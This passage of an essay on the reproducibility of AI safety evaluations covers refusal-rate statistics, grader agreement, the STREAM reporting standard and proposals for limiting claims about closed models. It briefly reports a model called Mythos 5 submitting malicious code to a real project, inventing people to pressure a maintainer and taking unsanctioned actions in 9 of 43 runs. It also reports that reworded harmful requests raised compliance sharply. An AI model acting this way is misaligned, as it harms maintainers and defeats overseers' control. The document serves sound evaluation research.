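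An evaluator who mainly wants to know how the model handles this kind of request should spend the money on new prompts rather than on repeated answers. Eight answers to each of 200 prompts require 1,600 calls and give a standard error of 1.3 points. One answer to each of 1,600 prompts costs about the same and lowers the standard error to 0.56 points. *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* (2026) found that prompts accounted for 59% to 95% of the variance in tests of code-writing models, depending on the model. At 95%, repeating the same prompts any number of times would shrink the standard error by less than 3%.

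A standard error calculated from one set of prompts estimates how much the score would vary with new prompts of the same kind, but it doesn't cover prompts written in a different style. When Latif and colleagues reworded harmful requests in 20 styles, the share that the open-weight model Qwen2.5-1.5B fulfilled rose from 13.1% for the original wording to 91.5% for the most effective style.

With one response per prompt, an evaluator can't separate *B* from *W*. A test with 95% refusals might contain ten prompts out of 200 that the model always answers, or 20 that it answers half the time. Telling these cases apart requires at least two responses per prompt, and more are better. The spread between runs is also hard to estimate from a few runs. *Towards a Standard, Enterprise-Relevant Agentic AI Benchmark* (2025) gives the relative uncertainty of that estimate for *R* runs as about 1/√(2(*R*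 − 1)), or 27% for eight runs. For two runs it is 71%. Latif's two runs show that the ordering of the four models can change, but they are weak evidence of how often it would.

Comparisons between models are more precise if all of them receive the same prompts. For two models with prompt averages *a* and *b*, the variance of the difference in their scores is

(Var(*a*) + Var(*b*) − 2 Cov(*a*, *b*)) / *N*

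If both models do badly on the same prompts, the covariance is positive and part of the variation between prompts cancels out. To keep this benefit, Latif and colleagues calculated their intervals by resampling whole prompts, together with every model's responses to them.

An evaluator who collects several answers per prompt can also score them differently. Because an attacker can retry after a refusal, the evaluator might count a prompt as unsafe if any of eight answers is unsafe. In the invented example, the model answers 5.5% of requests on average, but about 9.5% of the prompts would get at least one answer in eight tries. Both figures are correct, but a reader who doesn't know which one the evaluator used could mistake the difference for a change in the model.

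### The grader as a coder

Collecting more answers doesn't correct a grader that labels them wrongly. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) separates errors that shrink with repetition from the effects of the model, temperature and scoring method. Repeating the same design reduces errors from the choice of questions or random variation between answers, but it doesn't remove those other effects. The paper therefore recommends trying other designs and reporting how much the result changes.

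Qualitative researchers face this problem when they code interviews. A researcher can recode the same transcripts after a few weeks to check whether she still applies her categories the same way. A colleague can also code them without seeing her codes, to check whether someone else understands the categories the same way. Researchers who deliberately treat coding as personal interpretation don't use agreement between coders as a standard, but it suits studies that define their categories in writing, as safety evaluations should do for "refused" and "unsafe".

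Regrading saved answers is the equivalent of recoding, and it takes much less work. Latif and colleagues had the same grader judge the responses from their second run five times, and it gave the same label all five times in 98.67% of cases. The grader's inconsistency was therefore far too small to explain the new ordering of the four models. It did slightly change the gap between GRPO and the original, which was 5.5 points with the first set of labels and 4.5 with the majority labels. The program also recorded any failed call to the grader as "safe" without saving the number of failures, so some of the agreement between labels might be spurious.

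The graders agreed much less with one another. On a shared set of responses, a Claude Haiku model labelled about 23% unsafe, a GPT model 16% and a Claude Opus model 11%. An evaluator who switched from Opus to Haiku would report about twice as many unsafe responses from the same text.

Plain percentages of agreement can hide this, because two graders who both label most responses safe will often agree by luck. Researchers therefore compare the disagreement they observe with the disagreement they would expect by chance:

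agreement = 1 − observed disagreement / expected disagreement

A value of 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. Haiku and Opus gave the same label to 87% of responses and disagreed on 13%. Their rates were 23% and 11%, and two graders who assigned labels at random at those rates would disagree on only 29%. The formula gives 1 − 13/29, or about 0.55, close to the 0.56 that Latif and colleagues report. When each grader judged the same responses again, its agreement with itself was between 0.89 and 0.96.

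Graders can differ in strictness and still rank models in much the same order. Latif and colleagues report rank correlations of 0.95 to 0.98 between graders over their checkpoints. But in their results for three checkpoints of another model, OLMo 3, a different checkpoint is the least safe under each of the three graders. The choice of grader can therefore affect close comparisons between models even when the overall ranking is stable.

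*Who Writes the Codebook?* (Tamme, Hantel and Schepers, 2026) found the same pattern in qualitative data. The researchers divided 668 interviews from one organisation into 13,166 passages, which eight language models from five companies then coded. Each model wrote its own codebooks (lists of categories with definitions) and applied them three times. Each also applied a shared set, written by one of the eight, three times. With their own codebooks, the models' average agreement with themselves ranged from 0.76 to 0.92. Agreement between models using the shared codebooks was only 0.66 to 0.72, depending on the subject of the interviews.

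The comparison between models used one run from each, so the lower figure includes each model's own inconsistency as well as real differences in interpretation. The researchers also couldn't always tell whether a passage had no code because the model found no applicable category or because it failed to return an answer. Still, most models were clearly more consistent with themselves than with the others.

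The codebooks differed too. For comments about workload, Claude Opus 4.8 had separate categories for working hours, the causes of the workload, recovery time, stress and overall sustainability, whereas GPT-4.1 had only three. Evaluators who test refusals usually write the categories themselves, which avoids some of this variation, but they still have to decide how to label partial answers.

When the grader gives a number instead of a category, the choice of grader can affect the score more than the text does. In *Same Text, Different Numbers* (2026), several models scored the same texts on a range of qualities, and on average 34.4% of the variation in scores came from differences between the texts. The rest came from some models scoring higher or lower in general and from models disagreeing about particular texts.

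Later readers can repeat the grading only if the evaluator saves more than the grader's name. In *JudgeArena*, Lushtaku, Kargi and colleagues (2026) describe software that stores the grader's prompt settings, the limits at which it cuts off long texts, the software versions and a table with the verdict on each comparison. They prefer open-weight graders, partly because several well-known benchmarks relied on GPT-4o, which OpenAI has been retiring.

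If the original grader is no longer available, a reader can compare two runs by grading both sets of saved answers with a new grader. The new grader may be stricter, but it will apply the same standard to both runs. This requires the text of the answers, which Latif's released records for the eight-response test don't include.

### A consistent grader and an unexplained rerun

Agreement shows that a grader is consistent, but a consistent grader can make the same mistake every time. Tamme and colleagues had no human coding to compare with, so they don't claim that any of the eight models coded the interviews correctly. Several models may also share a mistake because they learned from similar data. Someone has to check a sample of labels against a standard independent of the grader, as Jordan did by labelling 100 responses blind.

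Computer code provides an unusually clear standard because anyone can check whether a program follows the rules of its language. *Impossible Code, Barely Changed Score* (Fetanat, 2026) used this check when repeating an earlier evaluation with 421 coding problems. The grader was a large open-weight model that read each answer and judged it correct or incorrect without running it. In a recheck of 1,280 answers, it gave the same verdict as before on 1,276, or 99.7%. Yet among the two retrained models' answers that weren't valid Python and so couldn't run, it judged about 60% correct.

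Fetanat had saved answers from the first evaluation and collected new ones from the same three models on different hardware. The models were the original Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct and two versions of it with further training.

| Model | Invalid answers, first run | Invalid answers, second run |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.39% | 0.40% |
| Trained with rewards from running the code | 0.42% | 63.04% |
| Trained with rewards from a grader model | 0.42% | 66.90% |

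The grader's scores barely reflected this. The score counted a problem as solved if the grader approved any of 32 answers, and for the model in the last row it fell from 96.67% to 93.95%. About a third of that model's answers were still valid, and the grader approved many of the invalid ones, so nearly every problem got at least one approval. A safety score based on several attempts could hide a change in the same way. If an evaluator counts a prompt as unsafe when any of 32 answers is unsafe, the score will be almost the same whether a tenth of the model's answers are unsafe or half are.

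Nobody knows why the answers changed. The saved text ruled out a length limit as the explanation. Answers cut off by a limit would mostly have lacked a closing bracket, but nearly all of the last model's 36,051 invalid answers had a surplus or mismatched closing bracket, and only one looked cut off. The original model's steady results also made a fault affecting all three models unlikely. But Fetanat loaded that model from a public source and the two trained ones from local folders, so the local files may have been damaged, or the software may have loaded them or formatted their prompts differently. The records of the first run didn't identify the exact model files or the serving settings, so they can't be compared with the second run's.

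This was a test of code, and the two damaged models came from the same training project, so it should probably count as one incident. It is still worrying, because the change was far larger than any that rounding or random sampling produced in the other studies, and the people involved had the models on their own computers. Fetanat recommends that each run keep the generated answers, the grader's inputs and verdicts, the generation settings and a checksum (hash) of the model files. For a closed model, only the provider can compute the checksum.

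## What developers' model reports disclose, measured against a reporting standard

Only the provider of a closed model can identify the files it runs or list the filters in front of them. The public learns about both mostly from the developer's model report. An auditor following Lincoln and Guba would first check whether that report is complete, and would need a list of what a complete report contains.

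McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues published the reporting standard *STREAM (ChemBio)* in August 2025. It covers only benchmarks, meaning fixed sets of questions or tasks, that test whether a model has abilities that would help someone make chemical or biological weapons. The team built on a checklist that one member had written earlier, and revised the draft after comments from 23 experts in government, civil society, universities and AI companies.

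### What STREAM requires

STREAM has 28 criteria in six categories:

- threat relevance (3 criteria): which danger the test concerns, which scores would count as evidence of it, and a sample question with an answer
- test construction, grading and scoring (9): the number and type of questions, the origin of the answer key, and who or what graded the answers
- model elicitation (3): the version tested, the safeguards in place, and the methods used to bring out the model's abilities
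- model performance (3): the scores, their margins, the number of runs, and results under other conditions
- baseline performance (5): how well people did on the same test, or some other comparison
- results interpretation (5): the developer's conclusions, what evidence would have changed them, and any notable disagreement about them

A report gets one point for each criterion it fully satisfies, half a point if it falls short but includes everything in the criterion's stated minimum, and no points otherwise. Some criteria don't apply to every test. For example, a test graded by a model has no human graders to describe.

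The elicitation category contains most of what a reader would need to rerun a test.

| Item | Minimum, for half a point | Also needed for the full point |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | Which versions the developer tested, whether any was identical to the released one, and whether each had all its safeguards or a reduced set | If the developer tested only other versions, an estimate of how their abilities differ from the released one's |
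| Prompts | A brief description of the prompting | How the developer designed the prompts, with examples if possible |
| Elicitation | A list of methods, including any tools, fine-tuning or scaffolding (software that organises the model's work) | A detailed description, including the data used for any fine-tuning |
| Sampling | A brief description of the strategy, such as keeping the best of several answers | The temperature and similar settings, and the limits on tokens or time |

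Prompts, elicitation and sampling form a single criterion, so a report can get half a point for it without giving the temperature or the token limit. Anyone rerunning the evaluation would have to guess both. A wrong guess could easily change the result, as Sarkar's experiment with output limits showed.

McCaslin and colleagues illustrate the effect of elicitation with a hypothetical model. It scores 47.3% under standard conditions, 52.6% with more scaffolding, and 63.7% when it also has higher limits and is scored on the best of five answers. A reader who saw only the last figure, without the conditions, could badly misjudge what the model does in ordinary use.

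The standard's minimum requirement for the model version mainly concerns how the tested model relates to the released one. It doesn't require a hash or any other fixed identifier, although the standard's sample text gives each version a name and a timestamp. A developer could probably meet it by saying it tested a "near-final" version with reduced safeguards. That is useful to know, but readers couldn't tell which configuration was tested, so a claim about it would still be what Ristea and Mavroudis call unbound.

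The information about safeguards is probably the most valuable part for outsiders, who can't get it by testing. McCaslin and colleagues cite an OpenAI report in which the version with safeguards scored higher on two chemical and biological tests than the version without them, so readers can't assume that removing safeguards makes a model better at dangerous tasks. They suggest that training the version without safeguards to always be helpful may have weakened it.

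STREAM is less strict about the grader. If a model graded the answers, the report must at least name the base model (STREAM's examples are GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5). GPT-4o has had several snapshots, so its name alone isn't enough to repeat the grading. To earn the full point, the report must give any details that could affect a replication, which a strict reader might take to include the snapshot.

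McCaslin and colleagues score only what appears in the model report itself, because they want readers to find all the evidence in one place. A report that leaves out human experts' scores on a benchmark loses the points for them, even if the paper that introduced the benchmark gives those scores.

The scores also measure the quality of the reporting, not of the test. A developer could run a badly designed test, describe it fully and get every point. Morse and colleagues made much the same criticism of audit trails. A full description at least lets an expert reader find the flaw.

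### Why brief descriptions can be enough

McCaslin and colleagues accept short or redacted descriptions where a full one would be dangerous, for example because it would reveal how to acquire a weapon, how to carry out a critical part of an attack, or little-known facts about pathogens. A list of jailbreaks (prompts that get past a model's safeguards) would also help attackers.

Their sample question shows how much a developer can remove. It is a request for a laboratory protocol for changing a characteristic of a pathogen, with the names of both blacked out. In the sample answer, a note replaces about 600 words of protocol. Readers still learn that the test requires detailed laboratory procedures and that this question is in the 54th percentile for difficulty.

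A developer can also leave out sensitive details without losing points if it gives them to an independent party, such as a government AI safety institute, and that party vouches for them. Readers then have to trust that the party checked them carefully.

The team also wanted to avoid creating much extra work for developers, who write model reports under commercial deadlines. The team drafted sample answers and found that a few sentences were enough for many criteria.

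### Three reports from spring 2025

In *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (October 2025), Reed, McCaslin and Righetti used the STREAM standard to score the reports for OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. These reports came out between April and June 2025, before STREAM existed, and were among the most detailed at the time. Some other companies had published no report on their leading model, or too little about ChemBio tests to compare.

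For most of the tests, two of the three researchers separately scored each criterion and wrote down their reasons. All three then met to settle the differences, in a few cases by majority vote. Before finalising the results, they sent them to the companies' safety teams and considered any objections. Only one researcher made the first assessment of the Gemini report, because time was short.

This procedure is sound and resembles the one qualitative researchers use when two people code the same interviews. But all three had also helped write STREAM, so they knew what each criterion was meant to cover. Someone working only from the text might give different scores, and Reed and colleagues accept that reasonable observers could disagree with some of theirs.

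The o3 report met at least the minimum for 11 of 20 applicable criteria on one test of laboratory protocols, but for only 8 of 22 on long biological questions. The Claude 4 report did so for at most 11 of 23 on any test, and the Gemini report for at most 5 of 19. When Reed and colleagues counted the best treatment of each criterion anywhere in the three reports, the reports together met 16 of 23 criteria at least partly, including eight fully. Each company could therefore have improved its report considerably by adopting the other two companies' better reporting practices.

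Reports differed in what they included, even for the same test. All three companies used a version of the Virology Capabilities Test, which covers solving problems in laboratory work. The Gemini report gave confidence intervals for its result but no human expert scores, while the other two gave the human scores but no intervals. Many model reports contain some basic information about elicitation.

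None of the three met the remaining seven criteria. Reed and colleagues single out the lack of sample questions, full details about elicitation, and any concrete statement of what evidence would have changed the developer's conclusion. Without the elicitation details, a reader can't tell whether a model scored low because it lacked the ability or because the evaluation failed to bring it out.

Some of the omissions affected what readers could conclude. In the o3 report, o3 and its predecessor o1 both scored 59% on the virology test, which suggests no progress. OpenAI had used a multiple-choice format with one correct option per question. The test's creators later recommended a harder format, in which the model has to find every correct option. In that format, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. The report disclosed the format OpenAI used and came out before the recommendation, so this was hardly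 concealment, but few readers would have realised that an easier format could hide a difference between the two models.

The Gemini report compared the model only with earlier Gemini models. When Reed and colleagues added human experts' scores from other publications, the model outscored the experts on three of the six tests and plausibly matched them on the others. However, the experts took the virology test in its harder format, so that comparison favors the model.

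The Claude 4 report included a private set of 33 questions about biological weapons. It gave no example, so readers couldn't tell whether the questions required the model to recall facts or to plan.

All three reports are about a year and a half old. Reed and colleagues had the impression that model reports had become more detailed over time, and developers have been able to use STREAM as a checklist since August 2025. The three reports' scores are therefore better evidence of which items developers tend to leave out than of how much a current report contains.

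### How often basic settings are missing

Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) made a much larger count for *Evaluation Cards*, a website that puts published test results into a common format. By June 2026 the site held 101,843 results for 5,816 models on 635 benchmarks. Most of the benchmarks aren't safety tests, and the results come from leaderboards and independent evaluators as well as developers.

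The results were grouped into 50,461 combinations of model, benchmark and metric, and each record was checked for the minimum information needed to rerun the test. Ordinary tests needed only the temperature and the maximum answer length. The temperature was missing from 93.9% of the combinations and the maximum length from 95.6%. Overall, 96.5% lacked at least one required field. Tests of AI agents also needed the evaluation's plan and limits, and none recorded either.

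This is a low standard, since a record could meet it without giving the hardware or the random seed. Across the 180 model-benchmark pairs for which both the developer and someone else had reported a result, the developers' records contained 0.0% of the basic fields on average, compared with 16.6% for the outsiders' records.

The figures may somewhat overstate the problem. About a third of the software-engineering articles that Angermeir and colleagues examined reported the temperature. *Evaluation Cards* collects many of its results from leaderboards and from files that other people have converted, so a setting that a developer mentions in an appendix might never reach the database. Reuel and colleagues attribute the gaps to the public record, but some information is probably lost between the original report and the database. Even so, a reader who looks up a score in the usual places will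 rarely find the settings with it.

Missing settings also make disagreements hard to resolve. For 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs, only one party had reported a result. Where several organisations had used the same metric, scores differed by more than a 5% threshold in 94 of the 181 groups of results. The threshold doesn't account for chance, so some of these differences may mean little. To explain the rest, a reader would first compare temperatures and length limits, but these are usually missing from the reports.

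In addition to these two settings, the EvalEval Coalition, which runs the site, encourages developers to disclose details such as the reasoning budget, the version of the testing software, how the test handled long contexts, and the number of attempts.

### Final settings or the decisions behind them

A complete list of settings describes only the final version of the test. An auditor reading an audit trail would also look for the reasons behind decisions, the prompts the evaluator tried and dropped, failed runs, and changes made midway. Several public bodies published guidance on evaluations in 2026, and they differ on how much of this they recommend.

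The US standards institute NIST released a first draft of its guidance, AI 800-2, on 30 January 2026. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* describes it as a set of preliminary, voluntary practices and invited comments until 31 March. The draft was apparently still the current version in July, when an international network of government institutes linked to it in its own guidance. In November, NIST began taking comments on a different draft, announced in NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026). ("SI" is the US government's current term for AI, and uplift is the extra ability that people gain from using it.)

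*Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), by researchers at Princeton University, describes several practices that the NIST draft recommends. Evaluators should document their protocol settings, track results, consider publishing results for each question as well as averages, and qualify their claims. The draft also lists releasing transcripts as an emerging practice. An auditor could use transcripts and individual results to check the grader's labels, among other things. But these records wouldn't show why the evaluator chose one prompt over another unless they included transcripts of the rejected prompts and an explanation.

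The Princeton researchers wanted NIST to make repeated runs a basic requirement. NIST's draft treats the number of trials per question mainly as a trade-off between cost and uncertainty. The researchers, who ran each task five times, argue that two models with the same average can fail in different ways. One may always fail the same tasks, which a user can learn to avoid, while the other fails unpredictably.

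The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose members include the United States, the United Kingdom, the European Union, Japan and Kenya, recommends something much closer to a qualitative audit trail. Its *Best Practice*, from July 2026, is meant for outside evaluators who run automated tests. It says that whenever they revise a prompt or setting, they should record what they changed, why, and how it affected the results. They should also record the settings they tried and discarded, and the reason for their final choice.

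Under the same guidance, evaluators should keep full logs of the model's inputs and outputs and of the grader's work, even for runs left out of the published results. They should label each log as a debugging, development or final run. If they find a fault, they should document it, decide whether to repeat part of the test, and record what they did. They should also save the model version, the provider, the settings, the prompt templates and an identifier for the exact version of their code.

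*What information should AI evaluators share?* is Canada's contribution to a series of posts by members of the AAIMES Network. It covers what evaluators should disclose, whereas the network's July document is mostly about what they should keep. The post recommends that evaluators give the model version, the temperature, and the system and user prompts, along with the version and prompt of any model used for grading. They should also explain why they chose their methods, disclose their relationship with the developer, and report how far people checked the automated grading. The post mentions that a grader model may systematically miscount refusals.

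| Guidance | Reasons for decisions | Discarded prompts | Failed runs | Changes made midway |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| STREAM | Some, such as for departing from a test's recommended method | Not required, though the full point needs an account of how the developer designed the prompts | Not required | Not required |
| International network | For each revision and for the final settings | Keep a record | Keep and label the logs | Record the change, the reason and the effect |
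| Canadian post | For the choice of metrics and methods | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |

STREAM is better than the table suggests in a few places. For full credit, a developer must disclose whether it decided before or after the test which scores would count as evidence of a dangerous ability. An auditor would look for the same thing in a dated log. Developers should also report notable disagreements about what the results mean, and results under other major test conditions, such as different safeguards. But they only have to report the number of runs included in the published statistics, so a developer could leave out a run and still get the full point.

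*Evaluation Cards* deliberately omits much of the evaluation process. Reuel and colleagues derived a framework from a review of 52 papers on evaluation practice, and it includes pilot runs and changes made during a test. They left these out of the website's fields because evaluators rarely publish them, and empty forms had discouraged people from using earlier reporting tools. Evaluators can document such decisions elsewhere, for example in a preregistration, a plan they file before the test. The website has a field for a preregistration link, but it was empty for every benchmark.

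Discarded prompts matter because trying many prompts and reporting only the best can raise a score by luck alone. Suppose an evaluator tries ten system prompts that don't affect the refusal rate, and each measured rate has a standard error of one percentage point. The highest of the ten will on average be about 1.5 points above the true rate. A reader who learns only that prompt and its score can't correct for this.

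To avoid the problem, the International Network suggests choosing prompts on one part of the test and reporting results only from another. Its rule of thumb is to use 70% to 80% of the questions for tuning and 20% to 30% for the final result, though it says the absolute number of questions usually matters more. In a test with 500 requests, this split could leave only 100 for the published figure. If the model refused 94 of those, the 95% Wilson interval would run from 87.5% to 97.2%, more than twice as wide as for 470 refusals out of 500.

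None of this guidance was written mainly for refusal tests on closed models. STREAM covers chemical and biological benchmarks, and the network's guidance explicitly excludes refusal tests, tests of how a model tends to behave, and the interpretation of results. The advice on keeping records would apply to a refusal test with few changes. The Canadian post is broad enough to cover refusal tests, but it is the less demanding of the two about decisions.

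A provider may serve a model in a degraded state, so the network advises evaluators to check early that their results roughly match the developer's published scores, and to investigate large gaps. This advice depends on better model reports, because if the developer hasn't published its settings, an evaluator can't easily tell whether a gap comes from a degraded model or a different length limit.

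### Short reports and full ones

The risk of helping attackers is the most serious reason to keep a report short. The Canadian post warns that publishing everything about a jailbreak test would give attackers a step-by-step guide, and recommends sharing such details only with developers and trusted institutions. A discarded prompt can be as dangerous as the one in the final test, since the evaluator may have dropped it for reasons that don't matter to an attacker.

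Publishing a test's questions can also make its scores less reliable, because if the questions end up in the training data of later models, high scores may reflect memory. Developers can also use published questions to generate similar ones for training, so the Canadian post argues that evaluators have to withhold a large share of a test to reduce the risk substantially. Reed and colleagues don't think this justifies withholding everything, because publishing a single sample question is much less risky than publishing a whole test.

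Saving logs automatically is fairly easy, but someone has to check them for dangerous or private content before they can be published. The network accepts that small evaluators may have to prioritise but does not say which records should come first. Developers may also consider their elicitation methods commercially valuable.

Full records, by contrast, can help people answer questions that arise later, as UK AISI's old transcripts did. NIST gives an example from SWE-bench, a test in which models fix faults in software. SWE-bench's public repository holds logs for the entries on its leaderboard. After people discovered a loophole involving the code's version history, they could go back through the logs to assess how far it had affected the results, which they could hardly have done from the scores alone.

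The Princeton researchers used full transcripts in a similar way on a customer-service test. Another model searched them for rule violations and quoted the evidence. The most common violations were incorrect charges and refunds, which the final accuracy scores wouldn't have shown.

Hazard is a good reason to withhold jailbreaks and some questions, and the risk of leakage is a good reason to withhold most of a private test. Neither is a good reason to omit the temperature, the length limit, the number of runs or the grader's version, which take a few lines to report. If the provider fixes a setting, the evaluator can say so. Omitting the temperature for 93.9% of combinations is therefore hard to defend on grounds of safety or effort.

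Discarded prompts and failed runs are harder to disclose in full, because the text may be dangerous and may take a lot of work to review. But an evaluator could keep the prompts private and still publish how many they tried, how they chose among them, and how many runs they left out and why. Readers could then tell whether a score came from one planned run or was the best of ten.

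## Two proposals for limiting what evidence from closed models may claim

An evaluator can report every setting of a test and still claim too much. The group that sent 500 harmful requests would be claiming too much if it wrote "The model refuses 94% of harmful requests" without giving a date or naming the service. In 2026, two groups of researchers proposed limits on such claims. One based its limits on what the researcher wants to conclude, and the other on who can check the evidence.

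### Versioning, credit assignment and restricted information

In *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?*, James Michaelov and colleagues describe three problems that can undermine conclusions about closed models.

The researchers call the most familiar one the versioning problem. Past answers are evidence about a model only if the same name still leads to the same model. A provider could ease the problem by letting users choose an exact version, keeping old versions available for a reasonable time and giving trustworthy assurances about both. To the researchers' knowledge, no provider does all of this. The fixed names that OpenAI and Anthropic offer partly meet the first condition, but both companies still retire models.

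Credit assignment is the problem of telling which part of a system produced an answer. A language model with a calculator does better at arithmetic than the model alone, so a tester who saw only the answers might credit the model with the calculator's skill. In a refusal test, the tester might credit the model with refusals that came from a filter. That mistake would matter to a customer who uses the same model through a service with a weaker filter. Michaelov and colleagues see no reliable way for outsiders to solve the credit assignment problem at present.

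The information restriction problem arises because a closed model usually returns only text. Suppose a doctor wants to know how confident a model is in a diagnosis. She could calculate the probability the model assigns to each diagnosis if its weights were open. With a closed model she can only ask for a number, which may not match that probability. Rare behavior is also hard to detect. A model that complies with a request once in 1,000 tries looks the same in most tests as one that never complies, and an evaluator would need about 3,000 answers to have a 95% chance of seeing it comply even once.

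How much these problems matter depends on the purpose of the study:

| Purpose | Is a closed model enough? | Is an open-weight model enough? |
|---|---|---|
| Show that a behaviour can occur | Yes | Yes |
| Generate solutions that someone can check, such as proofs | Yes | Yes |
| Evaluate a model | Only in principle, if someone deals with versioning | Yes |
| Compare models | Only in principle, if someone deals with versioning and credit assignment | Yes |
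| Explain a model's behaviour from its outputs | Only in principle, if someone deals with all three problems | Yes |
| Explain it from the model's internal workings | No | Sometimes, though the researcher may need the training data or code |

The entry for evaluation is more permissive than some of the paper's text, which also lists credit assignment as a threat to evaluation. The researchers partly reconcile the two by accepting that, if versions stayed fixed, people could evaluate closed models as complete commercial products without explaining why the products behave as they do. Evaluating the whole product is enough for many safety tests. Someone who wants to know what the public can get out of a service doesn't need to know whether the model or the filter refused, though that information is needed to work out what happens after an attacker gets past the filter.

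"Only in principle" may be a little too strict for dated snapshots. The framework treats versioning as either solved or unsolved, but the evidence on it varies in strength. Monitoring of OpenAI's endpoints found no changes in a combined 6.9 years, which gives some reason to expect a result from a snapshot to hold a month later, but much less reason to expect this of a result from a chat website.

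### Why one transcript can't establish a rate

An existence proof, as Michaelov and colleagues use the term, is a claim only that a system behaved in a certain way at least once, at a particular time. UK AISI's transcript of Mythos 5 submitting malicious code to a real project is an example. The claim that this happened would stay true even if Anthropic altered or withdrew the model, because it contains no prediction.

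Calculating a rate requires a count of all attempts, including those in which nothing happened. The transcript would look the same whether Mythos 5 did this in one run out of 40 or one out of 40,000. UK AISI did have a count, and the model took unsanctioned actions of some kind in nine of 43 runs, or 21% (95% Wilson interval, 11% to 35%).

Even this interval accounts only for chance variation under the test conditions. Changes after July could alter next month's rate, and more runs in July could not have measured their effect. To make a claim about next month's rate, the evaluator needs either new runs next month or a good reason to think that nothing important has changed.

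Existence proofs are therefore better suited to warnings than to reassurance. A single answer can show that a model is able to write a working exploit, but not that it won't write one. If a model complies with none of 500 requests, its true rate of compliance could be as high as 0.6%, because a model with that rate would have about a 5% chance of complying with none of them ((1 − 0.006)⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). This upper bound applies only to requests of the same kind and to the configuration that the evaluator tested.

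An existence proof also needs careful wording. In a checklist for authors and reviewers, the researchers count any statement that gives a model a trait or capacity as a general claim. "Mythos 5 is manipulative" is therefore a general claim, while "Mythos 5 invented several people to pressure a maintainer" is an existence proof. It is also safer to attribute the behaviour to the system than to the model, because a transcript can contain text from a filter or a second model.

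Authors who do make a general claim must then state whether the system is clearly identified, known to be stable and available for others to check. A model behind an API generally does not meet these conditions unless the provider guarantees the complete system, including its filters. Authors can still publish if they justify using such a model, for example because they are studying how people interact with a widely used product. Under the proposal, reviewers would treat a missing justification as grounds for rejection.

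### Adding an open model for comparison

Psychologists have had a similar debate, because many now use language models in their research. In *Proprietary LLMs impede scientific transparency and reproducibility*, a comment for *Nature Reviews Psychology*, McLoughlin, Palmer and colleagues (2026) argue for prioritising open models and standardising reports. Michaelov and colleagues also advise researchers to use an open-weight model whenever they can.

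The obvious objection is that an open model can't stand in for a closed one when the closed one is the concern. Millions of people use the commercial products, and another model's refusal rate doesn't show what those products will do. Michaelov and colleagues accept this. They think researchers who study AI's effects on people, or possible harms from its outputs, should generally study the systems in use and explain that choice. They don't accept a closed model's reputation for better performance as a sufficient reason to choose it.

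The reply refutes the proposal to replace the closed model, but not the proposal to test an open model alongside it, as Angermeir's team suggested for software engineering. Suppose the open model refused 80% of the 500 requests in the original test and 79% when a reader reran it, while the closed model fell from 94% to 89%. Something in the reader's procedure, perhaps her grader, may account for about one point of the closed model's five-point drop. This estimate is rough, because a grader can be stricter with one model's style of answer than with another's, but the reader could not have made it from the closed model alone.

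Researchers don't agree that such a comparison should be standard. Feuerriegel, Barrie and colleagues, in *A reporting checklist for large language models in behavioural science*, asked 80 experts to vote on what studies should report, and kept only items that more than two-thirds wanted. Fourteen items passed, including the exact model version, the prompts and the settings. Conversation transcripts and comparison with other models did not pass, so both are optional. The vote is weak evidence about safety tests, since conversations in behavioural studies may include participants' private remarks. But it does suggest that a general checklist won't guarantee the saved answers that later checks of a closed model depend on.

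### A claim inventory and three tiers of disclosure

In *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims*, Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues (2026) address their proposal to NeurIPS, one of the largest machine-learning conferences. They argue that the most consequential claims in AI safety are often the least reproducible. Authors who report a score on a harmless benchmark usually release the questions, but a company that reports that its model poses no biological weapons danger may release only a paragraph about its evaluation.

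One proposal would require authors to submit a claim inventory with any paper that makes a safety claim about a highly capable general-purpose model. For each claim, the authors would list the materials someone would need to check it, how openly they can share those materials, and any sources of uncertainty, such as later changes to the model. They would also state which version they tested, whether they tested it offline or in live use, and which filters and other components were active.

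A percentage normally counts as a safety claim only when authors use it to argue that a model is fit for release, below a threshold of danger or adequately protected. The proposal also covers any paper that tests for certain dangerous abilities, whatever the results, so that authors can't avoid the rule by wording their conclusions cautiously.

The strength of a claim would then depend on who can examine the evidence:

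| Tier | When it applies | Who can check | What the claim can support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public | Release would not materially add to the risk of misuse or other harm | Anyone | Ordinary empirical conclusions |
| Controlled | Release would be risky, but confidential review is possible | A confidential panel or approved auditors | Strong but qualified conclusions |
| Restricted | Even confidential review is not feasible | Nobody outside | Context or description, but not a decision to release or a finding that a model is below a threshold |

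One of their examples is a 94% refusal rate on HarmBench, a public set of harmful requests. For the public tier, anyone reporting this result would have to release the prompts, the grader's instructions, the scoring rules and a version identifier, with enough instructions for someone to rerun the test. A developer could do this, but an outsider could supply everything except an identifier that is sure to lead to the same system.

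The tiers don't fit that situation well, because Vishwarupe and colleagues sort evidence by how dangerous it would be to share and mostly assume that the authors have it. An outsider who tests a commercial model never had the provider's records. It is probably best to split the claim. "Our grader labelled 470 of these 500 answers as refusals" can go in the public tier if the answers are safe to publish, or in the controlled tier if, as in Jordan's study, some are not. "The model refuses 94% of such requests" needs a date and a warning that the provider may have changed the system. This follows the proposal's own principle of reducing a claim to what the available evidence supports.

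A red-team summary reports what happened when people attacked a system to find its weaknesses. Suppose a developer writes that outside experts found that its model does not dangerously increase people's ability to make chemical or biological weapons. To judge this claim, a reader would need the procedure, the threshold and the reason for choosing it, and the range of attacks the experts tried. According to Vishwarupe and colleagues, developers almost never publish the procedure or the reason for the threshold. If a panel can read them in confidence, the claim belongs in the controlled tier. If nobody outside the company can read them, readers may take the summary as an account of what the company did but not as grounds for releasing the model. If the experts had instead reported a successful attack, one transcript that a qualified person could check would have been enough to support the claim.

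For a "below threshold" claim, Vishwarupe and colleagues invent a paper about a model called Frontier-7B. The paper makes a claim in each tier:

- controlled: on 2,400 private prompts about weapons, the model stays below the threshold for a medium increase in people's abilities
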